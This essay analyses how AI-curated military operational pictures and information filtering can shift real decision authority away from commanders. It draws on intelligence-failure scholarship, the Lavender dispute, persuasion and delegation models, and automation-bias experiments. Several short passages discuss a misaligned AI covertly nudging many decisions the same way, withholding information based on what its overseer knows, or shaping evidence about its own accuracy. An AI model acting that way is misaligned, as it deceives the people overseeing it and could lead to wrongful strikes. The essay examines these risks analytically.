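*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a classic article by the American political scientist Richard Betts, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known failures, Betts wrote, the leaders who received the intelligence made most of the crucial mistakes. Analysts made them only occasionally, and the people who collected the information seldom did. The leaders went wrong because they held on to their own premises, believed what they wished to believe or were too busy to reflect. Betts argued that reorganising the intelligence agencies would do little to fix these problems.

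Betts's argument relies heavily on the ambiguity of evidence. When fragments point in several directions, readers interpret them according to what they already believe, so preconceptions matter most where the evidence is weakest. More data can make this worse. Pfaff mentions a similar result from probability theory, called dilation, in which new and relevant information widens the range of probabilities a person has to consider.

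Commanders with different prior beliefs can respond differently to the same accurate report. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the enemy is about to attack as if it is not. Before reading it, one commander puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds of an attack by four, which raises the first estimate to about 17 percent and the second to about 73 percent. If both would strike only above 50 percent, the second commander would strike and the first would wait.

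Paul Pillar, who oversaw US intelligence analysis on the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, reached a conclusion close to Betts's. In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011), he argued that leaders' own convictions drove major US decisions, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, far more than intelligence did.

Several writers on military AI also leave the main judgements to the commander. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and processing power can often bring people closer to it. A mystery may have no answer that anyone can recognise as right, however much data they collect. Identifying a vehicle or matching a signal to a known transmitter is a puzzle, and AI is already very good at these tasks. The enemy's intentions are a mystery, and commanders remain responsible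 for judging them.

In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a NATO-accredited air power centre's guide for commanders, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) similarly write that AI's "true power" lies in supporting human decisions, not replacing them.

Richard Farnell concedes in a Modern War Institute article that AI filters what people see, but he gives an example of what a commander adds. An adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone around an island chain, and commercial ships divert. The US commander has to offer the president options, such as contesting the zone, signalling presence without entering it, or staying out and applying pressure elsewhere. These options depend on the political objectives, the acceptable risk of escalation and the message to allies. Sensors can locate every ship near the islands, but that information does not settle any of these matters. Farnell therefore wants commanders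 and staffs to frame the decision before they use any analytical tool, and he warns that faster analysis does not by itself improve decisions.

These are the judgements of experienced professionals, and they describe how commanders should use AI as much as how they do. There is also a little direct evidence, such as an experiment in which West Point cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated than that of members of the public.

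Critics object that the argument about other channels holds only if those channels are independent of the picture. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, so a deputy who confirms what the commander saw, or a subordinate who calls in with the same news, may have read it there too.

This can undo the protection that prior beliefs seemed to give. If the sceptical commander in the example receives three equally strong, independent reports, the estimate should rise from 5 percent to about 77 percent. If two of the reports repeat the first, it should rise only to 17 percent. A display that does not show where its reports came from could therefore lead a sceptical commander to strike based on a single observation. The commander's prior belief may also have come from last month's display.

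Betts's own account of ambiguity is also a problem for this view. He warned that analysts can make leaders less alert to hidden dangers by resolving the ambiguities that contain them, but annoy leaders who want an answer if they don't. Leaders therefore tend to reward whoever removes the ambiguity. Betts expected leaders' own beliefs to prevail because the evidence could be read in several ways, but a map with a single symbol, or a summary that begins "multiple reports indicate", may leave the commander with only one reading.

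A commander can also veto only what someone proposes. The commander can refuse to strike a target on the list, but if an enemy column never appears on the display, nobody will ask for a decision about it. The veto is therefore a weaker safeguard in a headquarters that relies more on software to flag when a decision is due.

Betts and Pillar wrote mainly about national leaders, who usually had weeks or months to decide and several agencies to consult, whereas the captain of the *Vincennes* had a few minutes. Betts and Pillar's evidence is strong for decisions to go to war but applies much less to a decision to fire at a track.

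Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?*, a commentary on a series by Murielle Delaporte, argues that AI assistants alter the "cognitive chain of command" by letting officers question operational data in ordinary language, without special training. It says AI had no such effect while it worked in the background on maintenance, logistics and flagging images.

This probably underrates image flagging, since analysts may never look at the images that software does not flag. But the assistant does give commanders a new way to test a picture. A commander who once had to accept a selection of ten reports out of 400 can now ask about the other 390. If the same software writes both the briefing and the answers, though, the answers are not an independent check on the briefing.

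### The influence belongs to people

The third position accepts that the picture can move decisions, and disputes who is moving them. Its supporters can argue as follows:

1. People chose or approved the thresholds, rankings and filters that produce the picture.
2. People can change these settings, overrule the output or stop using the system.
3. When a system makes errors at a rate that commanders knew about and accepted, the errors follow from the commanders' decision.
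4. The software has no stake in what the commander decides.
5. The picture's influence therefore belongs to the people behind it.

US Army targeting procedure gives this argument considerable support. The Army's manual lists 26 roles in its cycle of choosing, detecting and attacking targets and assessing the results. In Pfaff's description, the commander sets the objectives, and the fire support coordinator chairs a working group that manages the list of high-payoff targets, the guidance for attacking them and the standards for selecting them. The intelligence officer directs sensors according to the commander's priority intelligence requirements, and a military lawyer checks that the plan is legal. An AI system that finds and ranks targets within this cycle works from priorities that people wrote.

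People also design the flow of information between levels of command. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College publication, describes a "deliberately structured information asymmetry" in which detailed data flow up from the field and short statements of the commander's intent flow down. Mission command is the Army's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. If commanders designed this asymmetry, they can redesign it when software starts to carry the data upward.

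Vendors have some of this influence too, because they choose a product's default settings, its screen layout and often its models' training data. A staff officer who never changes a default follows a choice that someone at the company made. When so many people contribute, it can be hard to determine who is responsible, as it was after the Minab strike.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known argument over who holds this influence concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, using the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

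According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

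If the officers' account is accurate, it strongly suggests that Lavender largely determined who was targeted. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Checking whether a target is male would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas.

The same account also contains the best evidence that people were in charge. The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender about 90 percent accurate. The army then approved general use of its lists about two weeks into the war. Commanders had therefore accepted that roughly one name in ten would be wrong, or 3,700 people if that rate held across the whole list.

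Commanders also pressed for more targets, according to the officers, and permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People rather than Lavender set these policies. They also chose the score threshold, and lowering it added more names.

Both readings can be right because they concern different choices. Commanders chose to tolerate one error in ten, and Lavender's output determined which people were wrongly marked. The officers said these included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One source said the team training Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Some of the system's apparent choices therefore began with a person's careless label, but that person did not select the individuals the system later marked.

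The commanders who approved the lists, the error rate and the brief checks can be fully responsible for the deaths that followed, even if they did not control who was listed. If reviewers approved nearly every name after 20 seconds, much of the real authority over individual targets lay with the software, under a policy that people had chosen.

### Choices that nobody made

Critics of the view that the influence belongs to people dispute its first premise, that people chose or approved what produces the picture. The premise fits a detection threshold well, because a threshold is a number that an engineer can write down and a commander can change. It fits less well for rules that a model learned from data.

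Pfaff contrasts conventional automation, in which programmers write the decision rules, with machine learning, in which statistical processes produce rules that nobody explicitly coded. His example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. Its developers deliberately chose photographs that would teach it this rule, as a demonstration, but a model can also learn such a rule from data that nobody arranged for the purpose. The people who train it may then approve its results without ever deciding that snow should affect the classification.

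A written summary involves many more such choices. A language model that reduces 400 reports to 150 words has to leave out most of them, merge others and choose between words such as "likely" and "possible". The staff may have told it to be brief and to put threats first. Suppose it then omits a remark in one report that the source has been wrong before. The commander may have approved the model, the vendor and the instructions without anyone considering whether the summary should include that remark.

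Supporters can reply that commanders do not specify every word a human staff officer writes either. Armed forces still hold commanders responsible for their staff's work, and nobody thinks a captain who drafts the morning briefing has taken command. This is a fair answer about responsibility but a weaker one about control, because a staff officer who selects the reports can have a great deal of influence, as March and Simon argued.

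A commander also has ways of supervising a captain that may not work on a model. The commander can ask why the captain left out a report, and may know from experience what the captain tends to overlook. A language model can also give a reason, but that reason may not be what caused the omission. An update can change what the model tends to leave out, so what the staff have learned about it may no longer apply.

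Supervision is even harder when allies share the picture. Lynch, an official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), said that allies used to ask only who could share what. With AI-processed intelligence, he said, they also have to ask whose model produced it, what data the model was trained on, what assumptions were documented, and what confidence threshold makes the intelligence usable in a given context.

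Lynch wants NATO to adopt common data standards and common documentation for AI models, and he considers this governance more important than additional capability. His proposal depends on people being able to control the picture's influence if they know enough about the models behind it. An allied commander who cannot get answers about a model is relying on choices made in another country, some of which may be undocumented. Good documentation would help the commander understand the training data and the thresholds, but not what a particular summary left out.

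### What would settle the disagreement

Several questions divide these views, and evidence can help with each of them.

- **How far can information move a decision?** The answer depends partly on what the commander already believes and on how much is at stake in each kind of error. It also depends on whether the commander suspects a slant. A wary commander who discounts everything a source sends leaves that source little power, but may also discard warnings that are true.

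- **Do people defer to what a system shows them?** A veto gives a commander control only if the commander uses it when the system is wrong. Officers who correct software as readily as they correct a colleague have kept their authority. If they approve its errors along with everything else, the approval adds little, and a rule that a human must approve each decision offers less protection than it appears to.

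- **What does history show?** There are cases in which people without command shaped a decision by choosing what to report, and cases in which leaders ignored the reports or demanded different ones. Starbuck and Milliken's warning about hindsight applies to both kinds. A useful comparison has to ask what the leader would have done with a different report, and not only whether the report was wrong.

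- **Would an AI system use the position?** The claim that all the influence belongs to people assumes that the software has no stake in the outcome. Errors without a purpose push decisions in various directions, and some of them cancel out. A misaligned AI system could push many decisions the same way, and each push could be too small for anyone to notice.

- **Can anyone check the picture?** March and Simon's argument about power depends on people rarely being able to check the facts they receive. A commander with quick access to the original evidence, and a second team that does not use the same software, could recover doubts that the display had removed. The check would have to include what the system discarded, and someone would have to finish it before the decision was due.

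## What models of information and authority predict

Long before armed forces used AI, economists studied how far information can change a decision, mostly with firms in mind. Their models quantify how close an adviser comes to making the decision, but the results depend on assumptions about what the commander knows and wants.

### When the commander cannot learn the facts

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. At first neither knows the outcome of any project, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. The superior then learns all the outcomes with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e.

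A superior who has formal authority and knows the facts picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends the project he prefers, and she approves it because she has no better information. He then has real authority without formal authority. If the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate learns them with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e. A subordinate who held the right to decide would control the choice whenever he knew the facts, which has probability e. Without that right, he controls the choice 1 − E times as often.

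The table compares a commander who has time to investigate (E = 0.6) with one under pressure (E = 0.1). In both cases a staff officer learns the facts 80 percent of the time.

| | Commander with time | Commander under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Commander learns the facts and chooses | 60% | 10% |
| Officer's recommendation prevails | 32% | 72% |
| Neither learns the facts, so nothing happens | 8% | 18% |
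| Officer's control if he held the right to decide | 80% | 80% |
| Control as adviser, relative to control with the right to decide | 0.4 | 0.9 |

When the officer has better information, both of his figures rise in the same proportion, so the ratio between them depends only on what the commander can find out without him.

These ratios assume that the subordinate's effort is fixed. In the full model, he works less hard to learn the facts when a superior may overrule him. If the officer would learn them 80 percent of the time with the right to decide, but only 60 percent of the time as an adviser to the commander who has time, the ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Software processes the same reports whether or not anyone acts on them, so 1 − E may describe an AI system better than it describes an officer.

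The effect on effort still matters for the analysts who check the software. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal who can give a decision to either a person or an AI. A principal who wants the person to keep learning about the options is more likely to let that person decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased, because people have more reason to stay alert when they cannot leave everything to the machine.

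### Overload and urgency

A commander who can check six proposals a day covers 60 percent of them if the staff send ten, but only 10 percent if an AI system sends 60. The advisers' share of control rises from 40 to 90 percent, although nobody's formal authority has changed. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm should keep superiors somewhat overloaded, because busy superiors interfere less and subordinates then show more initiative. That may suit a company looking for new products, but it is poor advice for a military headquarters, where an unchecked proposal could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

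Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose an enemy launcher can keep firing for another T minutes, and the commander has a 10 percent chance each minute of finding the best response. Let α be the share of the best possible result that the commander expects from the officer's proposal. If the future counts as much as the present, Aghion and Tirole's condition for approving immediately, without checking, is 0.1 × T ≤ α/(1 − α). A commander who expects 80 percent of the best result should approve immediately if the launcher has 40 minutes or less. At 50 percent the limit is ten minutes, and at 20 percent it is two and a half.

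An officer could exploit this by holding back a proposal until there is little time to examine it. Aghion and Tirole mention the possibility but do not model it formally. They add that a superior who suspects the tactic would treat lateness as a warning and give the proposal more attention.

### Why the interests must overlap

The commander approves a recommendation blindly only because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. Suppose she values a justified strike at +1 and a mistaken one at −4. Approving recommended strikes then makes sense only if more than 80 percent of them are justified. If she expects a lower share, she should refuse them all, and her ignorance gives the officer no control.

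An uninformed superior can also keep some power by demanding proof. Aghion and Tirole note that if the subordinate's information is verifiable, the superior can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful ones. A commander uses formal authority in this way when he insists on a recent photograph showing that a building is not a school, even if he learns nothing else about the target.

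In one extension of the model, the subordinate can choose whether to share early information that makes the superior's own investigation easier. Sharing benefits him only if her preferred project would give him a fraction of his best result greater than e, the probability that he learns the facts. An officer who learns the facts 80 percent of the time does better by keeping quiet if the commander's choice would give him half of what he wants, and by sharing if it would give him 90 percent. He would always share if he held the right to decide, because nobody could then overrule him. Keeping formal authority can therefore leave a commander with less information when interests diverge.

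*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI systems capable of strategic behaviour. Such a system might act differently depending on what it believes its human overseer knows, which would affect its incentive to share the information the overseer needs to intervene. The paper calls this idea speculative.

### A convoy that may be hostile

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior knows either everything or nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far someone who controls the evidence can influence a person who interprets it rationally. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The numbers in this example also fit a military case.

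A commander believes 30 percent of the convoys on a road are hostile, and strikes a convoy if it is at least 50 percent likely to be hostile. A curator wants every convoy struck. Without further information, the commander never strikes, because 30 percent is below the 50 percent threshold. If the curator flags exactly the hostile convoys, the commander strikes 30 of every 100.

The curator can get more strikes by flagging all 30 hostile convoys and 30 of the 70 harmless ones. Half of the 60 flagged convoys are hostile, which just meets the commander's standard, so the commander strikes all 60. The commander does this despite knowing the flagging rule and applying Bayes' rule correctly. A curator with formal authority would strike all 100.

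Bayes' rule requires only that the commander's estimates average out to the original 30 percent. Here the estimate is 50 percent for the 60 flagged convoys and zero for the other 40, which averages 30 percent. The curator can flag more convoys by making each flag only as reliable as a strike requires.

Half of the 60 strikes hit harmless convoys, so the commander is right about 70 of the 100 convoys: the 30 hostile ones and the 40 harmless ones left alone. A commander who ignored the display and never struck would also be right about 70. The information has changed 60 decisions without making the commander right more often.

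The curator's leverage falls as the commander becomes more cautious. The 50 percent standard suits a commander who considers hitting a harmless convoy and missing a hostile one equally bad. A commander who considers the first error four times as bad as the second should require an 80 percent probability that a convoy is hostile. The curator can then obtain at most 37.5 strikes per 100 convoys (30 divided by 0.8). If the commander considers the first error nine times as bad, the standard rises to 90 percent and the maximum falls to about 33.

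The curator also has to know the commander's standard. If it is actually 55 percent, flags that are right half the time produce no strikes. In Robertson's version of the courtroom example, the judge is especially averse to convicting an innocent person, and persuasion is less effective. The result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how averse the judge is. A curator who is unsure of the commander's standard would have to leave a margin by flagging fewer harmless convoys.

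*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, extends the model to people whose prior beliefs differ. Suppose 30 percent of convoys are hostile. If the commander believes the figure is 5 percent, the curator can get the commander to strike about 34 convoys in 100. If the commander believes it is 40 percent, the curator can get about 77 strikes.

A curator who wants no strikes has a much easier task. The commander will not strike on a 30 percent chance, so the curator can prevent every strike by saying nothing, as long as the commander gets no other information. The result is the same as if the curator had the right to decide.

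### If the commander does not know the rule

In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) writes that it concentrates on decision-makers who understand how their information was generated. Many users of an AI-built picture lack that understanding. A commander who wrongly believes that the curator flags only hostile convoys will strike every convoy it flags, so the curator can flag all 100 and get the same result as it would with formal authority.

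The commander might detect inaccurate flags by counting them. If 30 percent of convoys are hostile and flags are accurate, 20 convoys should produce about six flags, and the chance of 12 or more is roughly half a percent. But a commander who is unsure of the 30 percent figure may take the extra flags as evidence that the enemy is using the road more.

A commander can learn more from outcomes. If a commander expects one flag in ten to be wrong, and that expectation is correct, the probability of learning that five of the first ten convoys struck were harmless is about one in 600. A commander who knew the curator's rule would have expected five and would learn nothing new. Learning from outcomes requires someone to establish correctly, after each strike, what the convoy was. If the staff or software that curates the picture also writes the assessment, it can shape the evidence about its own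 accuracy.

Outcomes reveal much less about a curator who hides hostile convoys, because there is no strike to investigate.

Suspicion can also lead a commander to ignore accurate flags. Suppose the commander thinks the curator either is honest or flags everything. If the commander puts the chance that it flags everything above 3/7, or about 43 percent, a flag no longer raises the estimated probability that a convoy is hostile to 50 percent. The commander should then ignore every flag, and if the curator was honest, 30 hostile convoys pass unharmed.

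Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the curator cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. They defend this as realistic where a law requires disclosure, or where an organisation fixes its procedure in advance, as a rating agency does when it scores hospitals. Software with a fixed detection threshold fits the assumption better than a staff officer who can reword a report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the curator a better outcome if the commander is rational and understands the situation. In the convoy case, 60 strikes is therefore the most that any curator can obtain when the commander understands its methods.

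The arithmetic does not depend on motive. A detector that catches every hostile convoy and raises false alarms on 3/7 of the harmless ones would lead the same commander to the same 60 strikes, even if an engineer chose its threshold for unrelated reasons. Motive would only explain why a curator's false-alarm rate was exactly at the limit of what the commander accepts.

### Advice that nobody can verify

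If the curator can label a convoy "hostile" without evidence, a curator who wants every convoy struck will always do so, and a commander who knows this will ignore the label. The number of strikes then falls from 60 to zero.

Advice of this kind can still carry some information when interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when an adviser's claims can't be verified, the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Suppose a crossing may need anywhere from 0 to 60 vehicles, with every number equally likely. The commander wants to send exactly the number needed. The adviser knows that number but always wants the commander to send six more.

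The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the commander would expect it to be inflated. The most informative advice that the commander can believe uses two messages, "18 or fewer" and "more than 18". The commander sends 9 vehicles after the first message and 39 after the second, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that 18 are needed wants to send 24, which is 15 away from both, so he has no preference between the messages. He prefers the first message when fewer than 18 are needed and the second when more are needed.

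The adviser gains little from his bias. It makes the commander's information much coarser, but the commander still sends 30 vehicles on average, which is also the average need. If the adviser had the right to decide, he would send exactly six more vehicles than needed every time. An adviser whose claims can't be verified, and whose bias the commander knows, therefore has far less control over decisions than he would with formal authority.

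The commander may do better by delegating the decision to the adviser. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior prefers delegating to a better-informed subordinate over asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty. In the vehicle example, delegation produces a constant error of six vehicles. If the commander keeps the decision and uses the adviser's two messages, the typical error (the root mean square) is about 10.5. Without advice it would be about 17.3, so delegation is better until the adviser's bias exceeds 17 vehicles.

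Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Rules that require a human to approve an AI system's proposals may therefore bring less benefit than their drafters expect, though armed forces have legal and moral reasons for such rules that his model leaves out.

Dessein's preference for delegation does not always hold. Advice can do better when the size of the conflict of interest depends on facts only the adviser knows, as Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. They tested such a case in a laboratory. A worker saw which of four situations had occurred, and a manager then either chose among three projects or let the worker choose. In three of the situations both wanted the same project, but in the fourth the manager's best project was the worker's worst.

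Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with their managers' and distorted it when those interests conflicted. Their advice was more informative than the simpler theoretical models predicted, possibly because a few managers took messages at face value, which gave workers a reason to keep them meaningful. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the workers' advice. The stakes were modest, so the experiment is better evidence about the pattern of lying than about how much officers would lie.

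The payoffs in the experiment show why an adviser who is usually honest can still have a lot of power. Suppose the conflict occurs in 10 percent of cases, and the worker then pretends that the third situation has occurred. A manager who hears this message knows it is true three times in four. The manager should follow the advice, because doing so brings an expected 77.5 points, against 30 for the best alternative. The worker tells the truth in 90 percent of cases and gets his way in the other 10 percent. The deception works until conflicts make up about 23 percent of cases. An adviser's good record over many routine decisions may therefore be a poor guide to the few on which the adviser and the commander disagree.

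Advice matches authority even more closely in a model by the economists Deimen and Szalay. One division of an organisation honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and another division takes the advice at face value. The informed division gets its way whoever holds formal authority. Its reports are an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. The parties in the model also choose what to find out, so the result does not show that all honest advice has this power.

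### More than one informant

A second curator can greatly reduce the first one's influence if the two want different things. Suppose the second has the same evidence but wants no convoy struck. If the first flags 30 hostile and 30 harmless convoys, the second shows the commander which 30 are harmless, and the commander does not strike them. If the second tries to hide a hostile convoy, the first gains by revealing it. The only stable result is full disclosure and 30 strikes, even though neither curator wanted to inform the commander.

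If both curators want strikes, neither has a reason to expose the other's false alarms, and the commander still orders 60. A second informant does not help either if it relies on the same display. Competition helps the commander when the sources have different aims and their own access to the evidence, such as independent sensors.

The second curator's correction also has to arrive before the strike. If the claims can't be verified, the commander may learn only that two advisers disagree. A headquarters that asks two language models for a summary could get different accounts, and its staff would have to read the original reports to find out which was right. The models may also agree because they were trained on similar data.

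### What the equivalence of persuasion and delegation proves

Someone arguing that control of information equals control of decisions could cite *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019), which proves that two ways of influencing a decision-maker are mathematically equivalent. In a persuasion problem, a principal limits what the decision-maker learns, as a curator does by filtering the commander's picture. In a delegation problem, the decision-maker knows the facts and the principal limits which choices are allowed, as a higher headquarters does by writing the rules of engagement.

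By the theorem, any delegation problem of a certain type can be converted into a matching persuasion problem, and vice versa. Each set of permitted choices in the delegation problem corresponds to a way of grouping the facts in the persuasion problem. The principal's expected payoff is the same in both, up to a change of scale, so solving one problem also solves the other.

But the partner usually has different payoffs, because the construction swaps the roles of facts and choices. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk state that a principal facing the same agent, with the same payoffs, can generally achieve different outcomes by controlling information than by restricting choices. In their example, adapted to the vehicles, a curator reveals only whether the crossing needs more than 20 vehicles, and the commander sends 40 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. If a higher headquarters instead allows only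 10 or 40 and the commander knows the exact need, the commander switches to 40 at a need of 25, which is equally far from both choices. When the need is between 20 and 25, the commander therefore sends 40 under the first method and 10 under the second.

The theorem also has conditions:

- Facts and choices must both lie on a continuous scale, and the agent must want a higher choice when the fact is higher.
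- The principal who controls information may reveal a fact exactly or group it with its neighbours, but may not group the most and least dangerous convoys while separating those in between.
- The principal who controls choices must leave the lowest and highest ones open, though the payoffs can be defined so that nobody would ever pick them.

The theorem compares filtering a commander's information with restricting the commander's options. Neither principal has the right to decide, so the theorem does not compare either method with giving the order.

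### When advice comes close to command

In the convoy model, the largest share of convoys the curator can get the commander to strike is the commander's prior belief that a convoy is hostile divided by the standard for striking, up to 100 percent. If the prior is 48 percent and the standard is 50 percent, the commander will strike 96 convoys in 100 under the most effective flagging rule. The curator then has almost as much power as a commander, even though the real commander knows the rule. This is most likely in a crisis, when fear of an attack raises the prior and fear of acting too late lowers the standard. A crisis also leaves less time to investigate, which lowers E.

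The models also suggest that the adviser has the most power when the choice is a plain yes or no, no rival has the evidence, and the adviser either wants what the commander would do by default or has usually been right before. An open-ended decision that involves several informed rivals, such as the choice of a campaign plan, is much harder to control through the display.

Several of the assumptions fit a military staff poorly. Officers work for the same commander for months, so an officer who exaggerates may lose the commander's trust, and some people dislike lying even when it would benefit them. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which would preserve the subordinates' initiative. Commanders also rarely update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The curator has more influence than the convoy model predicts over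 a commander who defers to the display regardless of its error rate, and less over a stubborn one.

A learned model raises other difficulties. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the commander takes the model's flagging rule into account, but a commander can hardly do so if even the developers do not know the rule. It is also unclear how to put a number on an AI system's bias, or on how far its aims overlap with the commander's. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories largely predate modern AI and do not cover organisations in which an adaptive model is one of the decision-makers. It proposes continuously adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. This requires reliable evidence about outcomes, which is often unavailable in war.

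The assumption most likely to mislead is that the commander learns the facts independently of the adviser. A commander may seem to have a 60 percent chance of finding out what is happening, when 50 of those percentage points come from a display the adviser also controls. Only the other 10 points count toward E, so E is 0.1 and the adviser has 90 percent of the control that formal authority gives, rather than the 40 percent implied by an E of 0.6.

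## Experiments on how people use what a system shows them

Experiments show that people do not behave like the ideal commander in the convoy model. Some show automation bias and rely too much on the system, while others show algorithm aversion and reject its advice when it is right.

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong information from a system, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice or act because the system raised no alert. Errors of omission matter more for the common operational picture, because a curator shapes it mainly by leaving things out. However, the best experiment on future army officers measured errors of commission.

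### West Point cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail.

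After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

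| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of easier rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it against a guide. The adjusted rates account for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but they are higher mainly because they exclude the rounds with correct advice, about half the total. They are therefore the better estimate of how often bad advice misleads people.

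Even the adjusted rates may understate the effect on people who knew the answer, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. If participants were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the civilians' to wrong ones. The civilians scored barely above chance in practice, so some may have followed the advice because they were guessing.

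The finding that participants rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time is less convincing. Correct advice came in only about half of the rounds, so both groups would have had to reject it nine times in ten to reach that figure. But cadets who identified 77 percent of the aircraft during practice would usually have had the right answer before they heard the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, so the 45 percent probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

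The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots had made AI far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person had learned little about AI in between. The cadets were mostly men, all attended one American academy, and volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

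West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decisions in war, which may explain why they resisted bad advice. But background in AI did not significantly predict who made errors in the study, so something else about the cadets may be responsible. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the training made the difference, and they want the experiment repeated with sergeants, mid-career and senior officers, and other services.

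The civilian data came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, described in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The percentages include switches to both correct and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often they were wrong to do so.

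The experiment's main limitation as evidence about influence through the operational picture is that every participant saw the aircraft and gave an answer before receiving advice. A commander usually sees an already labeled symbol and may never see the image behind it.

### When the aid stays silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment on errors of omission in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, watched a map for waypoints, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

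The aid did not alert students to six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41 percent of those six on average, while students without it missed 3 percent. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed 65 percent of them even though the gauges or the map showed that the instructions were wrong.

The students thought the aid missed more events than it did. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to miss more events. Telling people that a system is imperfect may therefore do little to keep them looking for what it misses.

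The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. If a system's failures are random and no more serious than the events it catches, it is worth using. But a curator who can choose the six events on which the aid is silent can lead the staff to miss those events while still performing well on average. A headquarters that judged the system by its average results would see only the improvement.

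Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Participants missed about 31 percent of the events that the aid did not announce. A second crew member did not reduce this rate, nor did an order to verify the aid's instructions, an on-screen reminder or training about automation bias. The training did reduce errors of commission, in which people followed a wrong instruction from the aid, from about 64 to 43 percent.

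Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that professional pilots also made errors of commission. In a simulated flight, virtually all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

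### Doctors and missed findings

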